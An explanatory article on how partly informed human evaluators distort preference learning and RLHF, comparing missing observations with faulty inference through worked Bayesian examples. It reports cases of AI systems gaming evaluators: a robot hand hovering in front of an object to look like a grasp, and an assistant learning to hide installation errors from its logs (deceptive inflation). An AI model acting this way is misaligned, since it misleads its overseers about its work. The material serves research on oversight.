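# Partial observability in models of human preferences: missing sensors versus faulty inference

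## What does it mean to model a person's limited view?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from what they choose, rate or compare. A choice is evidence about a person's values only under some assumption about what the person knew. A diner who orders the soup may like soup, but may also have missed the second page of the menu, or read it and misunderstood it.

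Partial observability means that someone acts or judges without seeing everything that matters. The term comes from the study of decisions under uncertainty, where a robot or program usually has the restricted view. Here, the human whose preferences the system is trying to learn has the restricted view, and the system needs a model of that restriction before it can interpret what the human tells it.

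### Why values have to be inferred

Writing down what people want as a formula for a machine goes badly in practice, even for small tasks. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short video clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices were enough, and took the person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip formula by hand, and got a less elegant flip. Google DeepMind (2020) observed that it is often easier to judge whether an outcome has come about than to specify it.

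The backflip method is an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which chatbot developers adopted widely. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collect human judgements, fit a reward model that imitates them, and train the system to score well on the reward model.

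The 2017 announcement also described a failure that researchers still cite. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object instead. On screen this looked like a grasp, so the people comparing the clips rewarded it.

### From the world to a judgement

Several steps separate what happened in that simulation from the click of an evaluator's mouse. The world is in some state, and the person observes part of it, forms a belief about the rest, evaluates what they believe happened, and reports a judgement as feedback. Cognitive scientists use much the same steps to describe how people understand one another. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, modelled an observer who watches someone act and infers their percepts, beliefs and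 desires together.

The notation below mostly follows *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024). The paper proved that training an AI on judgements from partly informed people can push it towards looking good even when this makes it perform worse.

A state, s, is a full description of the world at one moment: the position of the ball, the camera and every joint of the hand. A trajectory is a sequence of states, s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The reward R(s) is a number for how good a state is by the person's own values, and the return G is the total reward over a trajectory:

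G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + γⁿR(sₙ)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum.

The observation function, P(o | s), gives the probability that the person observes o when the state is s. This function can be random or deterministic. For example, a camera in a simulator produces exactly one image for each state, but the image can still be ambiguous because many states produce the same one.

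The belief model, B, gives the probability that the person assigns to each possible trajectory, given what they saw. People don't actually hold a probability for every trajectory, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses a feature belief, which is how strongly the person believes that some valued property, such as correctness, is present. For the robot hand, the only feature needed is whether it is holding the ball.

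Bayesian updating is the standard of sound reasoning at this point in the chain. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write it as

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)

The new probability of each state is its earlier probability times the probability that the state would produce this observation, rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to one.

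As an example with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator starts out thinking that a grasp and a mere hover are equally likely. The clip shows the hand over the ball, which would look the same in either case, so the evaluator's belief in a grasp stays at 50%. Now suppose the scene also contains depth markings that look misaligned in 90% of hovers but only 10% of grasps. If the evaluator sees misaligned markings, the weights become 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for a grasp and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for a hover. After rescaling the weights so they sum to 1, the belief in a grasp is 10%.

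The evaluator scores the clip by its expected return under that belief. If a grasp is worth 4 and a hover 0, the clip scores 2 for the evaluator without markings and 0.4 for the evaluator who has and uses them.

Feedback is the last link, and most of the literature describes it with the Boltzmann choice rule:

P(choose x over y) = σ(β(value of x − value of y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The person picks the better-seeming option more often as its apparent advantage grows, and β sets how sharply that probability rises. With β = 1 and an advantage of 2, the person picks x with probability σ(2), about 88%. With no advantage, the person picks each option half the time. Lang and colleagues change the usual rule by using expected returns under the person's belief, where earlier analyses used the actual returns. So the evaluator without markings, comparing the hover with a clip in which the hand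 plainly misses the ball, picks the hover 88% of the time, even though both clips are worth 0 by that evaluator's own values.

### Two places where the chain can break

In the missing-sensor account, the person reasons soundly but does not observe everything that matters about the state. In the faulty-inference account, the person observes enough to support the right conclusion but forms a wrong belief.

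The invented evaluators can show both missing information and faulty inference. The one without markings ends at 50% because nothing in the picture justifies any other figure. A colleague who could see the markings but ignored them would also stay at 50%, although Bayes' rule gives 10%. Both would pick the hover over the plain miss 88% of the time, so their feedback would be identical, but a better picture would help only the first.

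Some cases are clearer. If a robot works in a room without a camera, its owner has nothing to reason from, however good their reasoning. At the other extreme, Casper and colleagues describe an experiment by Saunders and others in which people had unlimited time to check a model's summaries against the original passages, but still missed more than half of the critical errors.

An agent can reason soundly and still hold a false belief, which slightly blurs the boundary between missing observations and faulty inference. Evans and colleagues describe an agent who starts with a strong belief that a noodle shop is open and sets out for it, although it has closed. The agent updates correctly, but from a mistaken prior, the belief held before any evidence came in. The prior could be wrong because nobody told the agent about the closure, which is a missing observation, or because the agent saw a sign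 the day before and dismissed it, which is a faulty inference. The diagnosis can therefore depend on how far back the modeller starts.

Much of the technical literature does not separate missing sensors from faulty inference, because a single object, B, covers everything between observation and evaluation. Lang and colleagues show how a rational evaluator could arrive at B by Bayesian updating, but their main results allow any probability distribution. Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, told Daniel Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024) that "belief" covers both "how good the human is at interpreting the evidence they observe" and how much evidence the observations supply. Even a perfect reasoner can go wrong when the observations supply too little evidence, as in Emmons's example of the robot in the room without a camera. Emmons added that he was partly motivated by evaluators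 who compute less than the AI does, so that a fact they have not worked out resembles a variable they cannot see.

Leaving the two together in B is convenient for proofs. It is less convenient for anyone who wants to know what to fix.

### Noise, unsettled values and the learner's own view

Both accounts concern systematic error, not random error. The Boltzmann rule already allows for random slips through β, but β cannot account for everything else that goes wrong with human judgement. With any positive β, someone who knows the true values picks the worse option less than half the time. But if they believe that x is better by 2 when it is actually worse by 2, they pick x 88% of the time at β = 1, and collecting more of their judgements increases confidence in the wrong answer.

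Evans and colleagues make the same point with a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. This example involves temptation more than false belief, but the learner can make the same mistake. If it treats the smoker's systematic departure from their values as noise, it may conclude that they never wanted to quit. Emmons makes a similar distinction, using partial observability to describe which factors the person was considering at all and the Boltzmann rule to describe how noisily they weigh those factors.

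Annotators also differ in how noisy they are. A common remedy is to give each annotator a separate rationality parameter, β. According to a statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this can be too restrictive because the same annotator may be highly reliable on some types of prompt and much less reliable on others. We would expect this pattern if some of the apparent noise came from missing information or misreading, since both depend on the subject, but differences in care or interest could also produce it.

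People may also be unsure of their own values, which Lang and Forré distinguish from two other difficulties. A person might not have access to the whole trajectory, or might have access but lack the competence to judge it, for example to tell whether a mathematical proof is correct. Someone who sees and understands everything might still be unable to say how much it matters to them. Experiments on choice blindness suggest that this last difficulty occurs in practice. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when the experimenters swapped their stated preferences, and it is not obvious that seeing more of the two options or understanding them better would have helped. Lang and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming a single evaluator with a fixed reward function. Both accounts need something like that assumption, because an error about the world is an error only relative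 to fixed values.

The learner can have a limited view of the world too, and this is a separate problem. Lang and colleagues assume that the system in training sees the full state while the human does not. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that receives only noisy observations and has to keep a running belief of its own, b, about the hidden state. After taking action a and observing o′, the learner updates by

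b′(s′) ∝ P(o′ | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts where the world has probably moved, and the factor in front corrects that prediction using the new observation. The learner has to estimate both from data, so errors in its model of the world lead to errors in its belief, and then to errors about reward. The two problems are easy to confuse because both use Bayes' rule, but giving this learner a perfect view of the ball and the hand would leave the evaluator just as misled.

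### Which was the robot hand?

Researchers have classified the grasping robot in different ways. Casper and colleagues list it under partial observability because the evaluators watched two-dimensional renderings of a three-dimensional scene and could not tell whether the robot had actually grasped the object. Lang and colleagues write that the evaluators "misinterpreted" the movement, which sounds like faulty inference. Lang and Forré introduce it as a case of erroneous belief and a few pages later cite it as an example of restricted observation.

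Each description has some merit. A flat picture discards distance from the camera, so a hand in front of a ball can cover nearly the same pixels as a hand around it. But the evaluators were watching video. A hand looks bigger when it is closer to the camera, and a ball that stays put when the hand lifts is not in its grip. A careful viewer could have used cues like these if the clips contained them.

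The repair does not settle the question either. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make it easy for evaluators to estimate depth. The lines could have supplied information the picture lacked, or made information already in the perspective easier to see. To find out which, one could test whether a careful viewer, told what to look for, could sort the original clips into grasps and hovers, but OpenAI published no such test.

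We also can't tell from the approvals how sure the evaluators were. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that a grasp is worth 4 and a plain miss 0. An evaluator who thinks there is a 50% chance that the hover is a grasp, and who chooses with β = 1, prefers the hover to the miss 88% of the time. An evaluator who is certain it is a grasp but chooses more noisily, with β = 0.5, prefers it at the same rate, because β times the difference in expected value is 2 in both cases. People who knew they could not judge depth would still have rewarded the hovering hand, as long as the alternative clip was visibly worse.

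The missing-sensor account is probably the better default here, since the evaluators saw a flat image and the fix changed the image without retraining them. It may not fit every clip, though, because some may have contained enough evidence to reveal the trick.

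## Why can the same approval support different conclusions about values?

The robot hand case is hard to diagnose because nobody recorded what the evaluators believed. The kitchen example below is invented, including all its numbers, so we can specify its beliefs and values.

### A clean kitchen with solvent on the counter

A household assistant cleans a kitchen but leaves solvent residue on the counter. The cleaning is worth +2 to the owner. The learner knows about the residue but not whether the owner minds it, and starts at even odds. If she minds, the residue is worth −4 to her and the whole job is worth 2 − 4 = −2. If she doesn't, the job is worth 2.

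The owner looks around and either approves or doesn't. She approves with probability σ(v), where v is what she believes the job is worth. This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and an alternative worth 0. Call her belief that there is residue q. Then v = 2 − 4q if she minds residue, and v = 2 if she doesn't. With even prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(minds | approves) = σ(2 − 4q) / [σ(2 − 4q) + σ(2)]

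Suppose she saw the residue and knew what it was, so q = 1. An owner who minds would approve with probability σ(−2) ≈ 0.119, and an owner who doesn't mind would approve with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.881. The learner gets

0.119 / (0.119 + 0.881) ≈ 0.12

A single approval has taken it from an even split to fair confidence that residue is fine.

Now suppose she thought residue only 10% likely, so q = 0.1. If she minds, the job seems to be worth 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, and she approves with probability σ(1.6) ≈ 0.832. The result is

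0.832 / (0.832 + 0.881) ≈ 0.49

The approval now says almost nothing about residue, because she would probably have approved either way.

She could have arrived at 10% in at least two ways. The cause might be a missing sensor, if the solvent dries clear and odourless and she has only her general knowledge that about one job in ten leaves residue. Or it might be faulty inference, if the solvent leaves a haze that a competent observer would recognise as probable residue, and she sees the haze but takes it for a trick of the light. The formula contains q but not the reason for it, so the learner ends up at 0.49 in both cases.

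### A second approval, after a test strip

Someone now presses a test strip to the counter, and it comes up positive. Such strips turn positive on 81% of counters with residue and 1% of counters without it. A competent reader who started with a 10% probability of residue would weigh 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 for residue against 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for no residue, and raise the probability to 0.081 / 0.090 = 90%. The owner looks at the strip, judges the same job again, and approves again. We assume that her two answers are independent given her values and her beliefs at each point.

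On the missing-sensor account, she reads the strip correctly and q rises to 0.9. If she minds residue, the job now seems to be worth 2 − 3.6 = −1.6, and she approves with probability σ(−1.6) ≈ 0.168. The learner multiplies the probabilities of the two approvals:

- minds: 0.832 × 0.168 ≈ 0.140
- doesn't mind: 0.881 × 0.881 ≈ 0.776
- P(minds) = 0.140 / (0.140 + 0.776) ≈ 0.15

On the faulty-inference account, she can't read the strip and q stays at 0.1:

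- minds: 0.832 × 0.832 ≈ 0.692
- doesn't mind: 0.881 × 0.881 ≈ 0.776
- P(minds) = 0.692 / (0.692 + 0.776) ≈ 0.47

So the two accounts agree on the first approval but disagree on the second. They would also disagree if the second answer were "no", as the table of the learner's final probability that she minds shows.

| Owner's response to the strip | She approves again | She disapproves |
|---|---|---|
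| Reads it correctly (q = 0.9) | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| Can't read it (q = 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The learner learns a lot from either answer if she can read the strip, and little if she can't. This difference affects what the assistant does next, because the solvent job's expected value to her is about 1.4 at 0.15 but only about 0.1 at 0.47.

The strip separates the accounts only because the example assumes a different response to it under each one. In a real kitchen, an owner who couldn't notice the residue might also be unable to understand test strips, and one who misjudged a haze might easily understand a strip that turns red next to the word "solvent". The owner's second answer shows how she interprets the strip, but is only indirect evidence of how she reached her first belief.

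The learner usually won't know which account is right, so her approvals change its view of both her values and her understanding. If it gives each account a 50% chance, two approvals leave the probability that she minds residue at about 35%. They also lower the probability that she read the strip correctly from 50% to about 38%, because an owner who read it correctly and minded residue would probably have objected.

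### Inferring beliefs and values together

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) modelled how observers jointly attribute beliefs and desires. Evans and colleagues later built a learner that infers both from people's movements, along with how strongly each person favours immediate rewards.

Their agents walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. There is a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and a donut chain with more than one branch. The learner sees only the route, and describes each possible agent by five quantities:

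θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

Here p(s) is what the agent believes about the world at the start, such as which shops are open. U gives the utility of each place to eat, the counterpart of reward in the kitchen. Y is the agent's type, k is how steeply it discounts later rewards, and α plays the role of β in the Boltzmann rule. For each combination, the learner works out how such an agent would plan and how probable the observed route would be. Bayes' rule does the rest:

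P(θ | route) ∝ P(route | θ) × P(θ)

The agent discounts hyperbolically, so a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Take k = 1 per day. The agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only 110/2 = $55 to it today. If both offers are 30 days further away, the preference reverses, because $110 after 31 days is worth 110/32 ≈ $3.4 and $100 after 30 days is worth 100/31 ≈ $3.2. The agent therefore plans to wait for the larger sum, but on day 30 it changes its mind and takes the $100.

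A "Naive" agent doesn't foresee such reversals. In the paper's example, Alice sets out for the vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. A "Sophisticated" agent foresees the reversal, so Beth, who has similar preferences, takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid walking past the donuts.

Beth could also have taken the detour because she wrongly believed the noodle shop was open, then settled for the cafe as her second choice. Evans and colleagues plotted how plausible each combination of noodle utility and prior belief was, given her route. If she was confident that the shop was open, a strong liking for noodles is most plausible, but if she didn't think it was open, every level of liking is equally plausible.

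In the kitchen example, approval is evidence of the owner's attitude to residue only if the owner thought there was residue, just as walking past the noodle shop is evidence of the walker's attitude to noodles only if she thought she could buy some. In both cases, the learner needs to know what the person believed before it can infer what they value from their behaviour.

The model fits the missing-sensor account better than the faulty-inference account because these agents always update correctly, even from a bad prior. For example, no setting of θ describes a walker who reads the "closed" sign and misunderstands it.

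The paper's best-known number comes from an example that involves discounting but no false belief. The learner sees the same agent eat at the donut chain twice and at the vegetarian cafe once, taking Beth's detour to reach the cafe. The model assigns a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that the agent prefers the cafe, even though the agent chose it less often. The detour makes sense as a way to avoid temptation, and the donut visits make sense as giving in to it or, on the occasion when a road is closed, as having no way around it. Under a model without time inconsistency, the inference is that the agent prefers donuts, and the detour can only be explained as noise. The 0.59 figure rises as the learner's prior gives less probability to large amounts of noise.

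That probability is modest, and three lunches are probably too little evidence for a higher one. Still, the result shows that counting choices can lead to the wrong conclusion even when the learner has seen every choice correctly.

### What human judges made of the same routes

Alice and Beth were fictional, so Evans and colleagues could not check the model against real preferences. They compared it with human judges instead, reasoning that people are practised at working out what others want in simple everyday settings.

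The first experiment had 120 participants in two groups, one for Alice's route and one for Beth's. The participants knew that the agent had accurate knowledge of the restaurants, and had seen two episodes suggesting that it preferred the vegetarian cafe. Each group used a scale from 1 to 3 to rate four explanations chosen from those that people had written most often in a pilot study. For Alice's route, the explanations were temptation, a wish for variety, a preference for donuts and the cafe being too far. For Beth's, they were avoiding temptation, variety, enjoying the walk and trying the noodle shop. Temptation got the highest ratings for Alice, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth.

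In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier episodes and had no assurance that the agent knew the facts. The noodle shop on Beth's route was now closed, and the two donut stores on Alice's could differ in quality. Thirty-one people explained Alice's route in their own words and 40 explained Beth's. The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and other. False belief and preference now scored higher than temptation. One participant wrote of the agent on Alice's route, "He did not know there was a closer location".

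Participants therefore explained nearly the same routes differently when the agent's knowledge was in doubt. The change in knowledge may not explain the whole difference, because the first group also had evidence that the agent preferred the cafe and chose from ready-made explanations. The model and the participants agreed on the three highest-scoring categories out of four, which means only that both scored "other" lowest.

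In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and said which place they thought the agent preferred. The cafe got 54% of the answers, compared with the model's 59%. The paper reports a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, so the range includes an even split. If each person gave one independent answer, the usual margin for a sample of 50 would be nearer 14 points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a majority of people would choose the cafe. It is better evidence that people don't just count choices, because if they did, nearly everyone should have said donuts.

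Agreement with human judges also doesn't establish accuracy, since the judges might share the model's mistake. Evans and colleagues listed finding another standard as a priority for later work. One alternative is to simulate agents whose beliefs and desires the researchers set. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) takes this approach and states that researchers can check the inferred mental states only because they know the true ones. Theorists have since proved that behaviour alone can't determine how much of a choice comes from values and how much from error.

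Researchers still use joint inference where they suspect that choices reflect more than preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applied it to language models playing three games in which private and group interests conflict. A player might cooperate out of concern for the other player, or because it has misjudged what the other player will do. The paper's method estimates the weight a player gives each kind of outcome together with habits such as planning only a short way ahead, repetition and random lapses. It predicted held-out choices better than a version that assumed optimal planning.

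### What a learner infers when it assumes full information

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's behavior. In its standard form, it assumes that the person acts nearly optimally and knows the state of the world. In an essay on how this can go wrong, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels from home to a cafe that has already closed. A learner that assumes full knowledge can't explain the trip by a wish for a drink, because nobody who knew the cafe was closed would go there to get one. It has to infer some other motive, which may be that the person enjoys going for walks.

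Their second example is someone who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. The person may falsely believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. The person wants what the drug actually does only in the last case. The false belief might come from faulty inference, if the person misjudged the evidence, or from never having seen the evidence. Taking the wrong pill looks more like a missing observation, at least if the bottles were hard to tell apart. A learner that assumes the person has full information and reasons well will infer that they want the side effects.

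Steinhardt and Evans note the opposite error, in which a person acting on good grounds may seem irrational because they know more than the learner supposes. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Treatment A is best for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for the rest, who have high blood pressure. The doctors check blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset leaves it out. Standard inverse reinforcement learning could infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors make a mistake 25% of the time.

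The data fit that conclusion as well as they fit the true one. Benac and colleagues write that the choice between them depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors more. They side with the doctors, and ask how much unrecorded information would be needed to make the decisions look nearly optimal. Their method first fits one reward function to the recorded data, then adds the smallest adjustments for each patient that bring the predicted treatments close enough to the actual ones. The size of the adjustments indicates how much information may be missing, but doesn't recover the missing facts. They distinguish this problem from partial observability in the usual sense, where part of the state is hidden from both the decision-maker and the researcher. The kitchen example is the reverse of the medical one, since the learner knows about the residue and the owner may not.

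A person's information may also improve while the learner is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a film recommender whose user is still finding out which genres they like. If the learner knows only that the user's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero, it can do well at identifying the user's best option, but no method can guarantee learning how much better that option is than the others. The paper obtains a stronger guarantee by assuming more about how the user learns, namely that they follow the Boltzmann rule with estimates that converge on the true values. The learner can then gradually infer the sizes of the rewards as well from how often the user chooses each option.

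A learner with the wrong assumptions can still predict behavior accurately, so its predictions may not reveal the mistake. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that accounts for the goal could reach 100%, but small errors in its model of the plan could make it less accurate than the first. The first learner would still fail badly if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because it would predict that the person would continue the boring task. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) supports the general concern with a mathematical analysis, which finds that very mild errors in the model of the person can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

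Considering a second explanation can at least keep a learner from becoming overconfident. Steinhardt and Evans simulated inferences about a woman who has nine days to write a paper and waits until the last day. After six days of waiting, a learner that allowed only for noise was very confident that she didn't care about the paper. A learner that also allowed for procrastination, modeled as hyperbolic discounting, never became confident of this. Similarly, in the closed cafe example, a learner can infer ignorance only if its hypotheses include it.

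### Inattention and forgetting

Some errors fit neither account well. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who plan as if certain objects were not on the road. In its simplest simulation, reaching the goal earns 100 points and hitting a parked car loses 100. A car that drives onto ice slips sideways with probability 0.4. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses the first of two patches but avoids the second, while a driver with a strong tendency crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

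A learner that assumed this driver had taken in the whole scene could mistake inattention for indifference to a crash. The driver could see the ice and planned soundly given the objects they had in mind. The error was in the selection of those objects, and one could describe it as the failure of a sensor inside the head or as a flaw in reasoning.

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether such biases can be recovered from behaviour, using 1,000 simulated drivers with 125 trips each. Their method was better at recovering a tendency to ignore traffic cones, where a collision loses only 10 points, than a tendency to ignore parked cars. In their model, drivers attend to objects partly according to how many points they would lose by ignoring them. For parked cars, this largely outweighs the bias, so the more dangerous bias is less visible in their driving. The drivers were simulated from the same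 model that the method assumes, so the test doesn't show how well it would work on people.

Forgetting fits the missing-sensor account even less well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a learner that tries to infer someone's goals from their laptop keystrokes. The person keeps forgetting their passwords and resetting them, so the learner may infer that their goal is to reset passwords.

The usual formal model of limited information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An agent in a POMDP holds a belief about the world and updates it by Bayes' rule. It may never have seen some fact, but it doesn't lose a fact it has seen unless the world might have changed since. The laptop's owner chose the password, typed it twice and perhaps logged in with it the next morning. Under a sensor model, the owner still knows the password, so ignorance can't explain the reset.

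Assuming that the person never saw the password would explain the reset but not the successful login. Assuming that every memory fades at the same rate wouldn't be enough either, because, as Steinhardt and Evans point out, people forget some strings of characters and not others. The learner would need to know which passwords people tend to remember, and it couldn't get that from a record of everything that appeared on the screen.

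## What goes wrong when a learner assumes the person saw everything?

The learner in the kitchen example allowed for the possibility that the owner had missed the residue. Standard RLHF is instead a naive learner, which fits its reward model as if the person had seen and understood everything. Lang and colleagues worked out the consequences of this assumption under otherwise favorable conditions, where the learner has unlimited comparisons and the right model of the evaluator's noise.

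### How good it looks, not how good it is

Write s for a whole trajectory and o for everything the evaluator observes while it unfolds. The evaluator scores what they saw by its expected return under their belief:

V(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

These scores then enter the Boltzmann rule.

The naive learner works backwards from the choices. If the evaluator picks one trajectory over another 88% of the time and β = 1, the learner concludes that its return is higher by 2. That would be correct if the evaluator had scored the actual returns. But the scores came from V, so the learner recovers a different function:

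G_obs(s) = V(O(s))

Here O(s) is what the evaluator sees when s happens. The learner recovers G_obs only up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any ranking. It assigns the same value to two trajectories that look the same to the evaluator, however much they differ.

Training then searches for a good policy, a rule for choosing actions. The true quality of a policy π is J(π), the average of G over the trajectories it produces. The naive learner instead maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs.

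### An assistant that can hide its errors

In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The assistant first installs a graphics driver, which always works and is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running computations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also change the command to discard error messages but keep success messages. The evaluator dislikes concealment, so hiding a failure subtracts a further penalty r, which we set to 1.

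| What happens | What the log shows | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant stops after the driver | Driver installed | 1 |
| CUDA installs | Driver and CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error shown | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | Driver installed | −5 |

A log that mentions only the driver is ambiguous. Let h be the evaluator's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see such a log. They value it at

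h × (−5) + (1 − h) × 1 = 1 − 6h

A visible error is worth −4, so hiding a failure looks better than showing it whenever 1 − 6h > −4, or when the evaluator's suspicion h is below 5/6 (about 0.83). For a concealment penalty r, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), so an evaluator who minds concealment more needs less suspicion to deter it. With r = 5, the threshold is 50%.

The learner's final behavior also depends on how likely CUDA is to install. The table gives each policy's true average return and how good it looks to a trusting evaluator (h = 0.5) and a suspicious one (h = 0.9).

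| Chance CUDA installs | Policy | True average, J | J_obs at h = 0.5 | J_obs at h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try CUDA, show errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Try CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.86 |

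When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the best policy is to try installing it and show any errors. The assistant learns this policy from the suspicious evaluator, but learns to hide errors from the trusting one. The trusting evaluator's feedback gives hiding errors an average score of 4.5, compared with 3.5 for showing them.

When CUDA installs only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after installing the driver, but neither evaluator gets an assistant that does. The trusting evaluator again gets one that hides errors. The suspicious evaluator gets one that keeps trying to install CUDA and leaves the errors visible, for a true average reward of −2.5, when stopping would have earned 1. No other level of suspicion would help, because hiding errors always looks better than stopping. If the installation fails, hiding the error leaves the same log as stopping, and if it succeeds,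 the log shows a success.

The evaluator cannot always compensate by choosing according to a different rule. Lang and colleagues give a small example in which no pattern of choices makes the learner prefer the best option. An assistant has three options, of which a and b are equally good and c is better. Options b and c look identical to the evaluator, and an attempt at c occasionally produces a instead. If the evaluator's choices favour the appearance that b and c share, the learner picks b, which produces that appearance every time. If they favour the appearance of a, it picks a.

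### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues classify these failures by the evaluator's mistakes. A trajectory's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

For a policy, E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages over the trajectories it produces. The paper then compares the learned policy with a truly optimal one:

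- Deceptive inflation: the learned policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- Overjustification: the learned policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J. It corrects an unduly low opinion, at the expense of what the evaluator wanted.

With a 50% chance of success and a trusting evaluator, a hidden failure looks worth −2 but is really worth −5. Because this happens half the time, hiding errors raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5, which is deceptive inflation. With a 10% chance and a suspicious evaluator, trying CUDA openly lowers the average underestimation from 5.4 to 0, but it also lowers the true return from 1 to −2.5, which is overjustification. The evaluator rates this learned policy correctly, and the harm comes from having underrated the policy that the assistant abandoned. With a 10% chance and a trusting evaluator, the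 learned policy shows both deceptive inflation and overjustification.

According to the paper's theorem, when observations are deterministic, a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs.

The proof is short. For any trajectory, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

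E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal policy, so J_obs − J is larger for it. E⁺ − E⁻ equals this difference, so the learned policy must also have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. If E⁺ is higher, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is also higher. If E⁻ is lower, it meets the definition of overjustification, because its J is also lower.

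Deterministic observations ensure that the naive learner recovers G_obs, which is where the proof starts. If observations were random, the same pair of trajectories would look different on different occasions. The choice rate would then be an average of several values of σ, and inverting it would not generally give the difference in average scores. The comparison of errors doesn't require observations to be deterministic. Emmons told Filan that he expects the same trade-off wherever a process maximises how good the world looks to a person, whether or not it uses RLHF.

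The theorem classifies a naive learner's failures, but doesn't show how often they happen or how serious they are. Nor does "deceptive" imply intent. Emmons said the definition deliberately leaves out the assistant's internal reasoning. Behaviour counts as deceptive if trial and error favours it and it leaves people with rosier beliefs than the facts support.

### Is overjustification a fair price?

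Filan objected that overjustification may not be so bad, because someone worried about what an AI is doing might be glad that it makes an effort to show them. Emmons largely agreed. He called it a tax on caution and a counterweight to deception, because the same training that rewards an AI for hiding failures also rewards it for revealing successes.

Proving success to the evaluator sometimes lowers the average value only modestly. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant that has installed Python can try to install NumPy, a mathematics package, with a 50% chance of success. Success is worth 5 and failure, which always shows in the log, is worth −1. A successful installation normally leaves no message, so its log looks the same as if the assistant had never tried. Detailed logging would prove the success, but the long output annoys the evaluator, which reduces the value of success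 by 1. Installing quietly is worth 2 on average, and installing with detailed logging is worth 1.5.

An evaluator who thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning success values it at 0.5. Quiet installation looks worth −0.25, so the learner turns on detailed logging, which loses the evaluator half a point. An evaluator who puts the chance at 90% does worse. They value a silent log at 4.5 and get an assistant that never attempts the installation, because doing nothing always produces a silent log.

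Losing half a point to avoid that seems reasonable. In the CUDA example with a 10% chance of success, the loss is 3.5 points, and it only serves to prove that the assistant isn't hiding a failure it didn't need to risk.

Whether the extra information is worth the lost reward also depends on what the reward includes. J is supposed to count everything the evaluator cares about. If that includes being informed, then overjustification by definition gives the evaluator extra information by sacrificing things they value more. But a developer may also want the information for reasons outside the task, such as deciding whether to release the system, in which case J overstates the loss.

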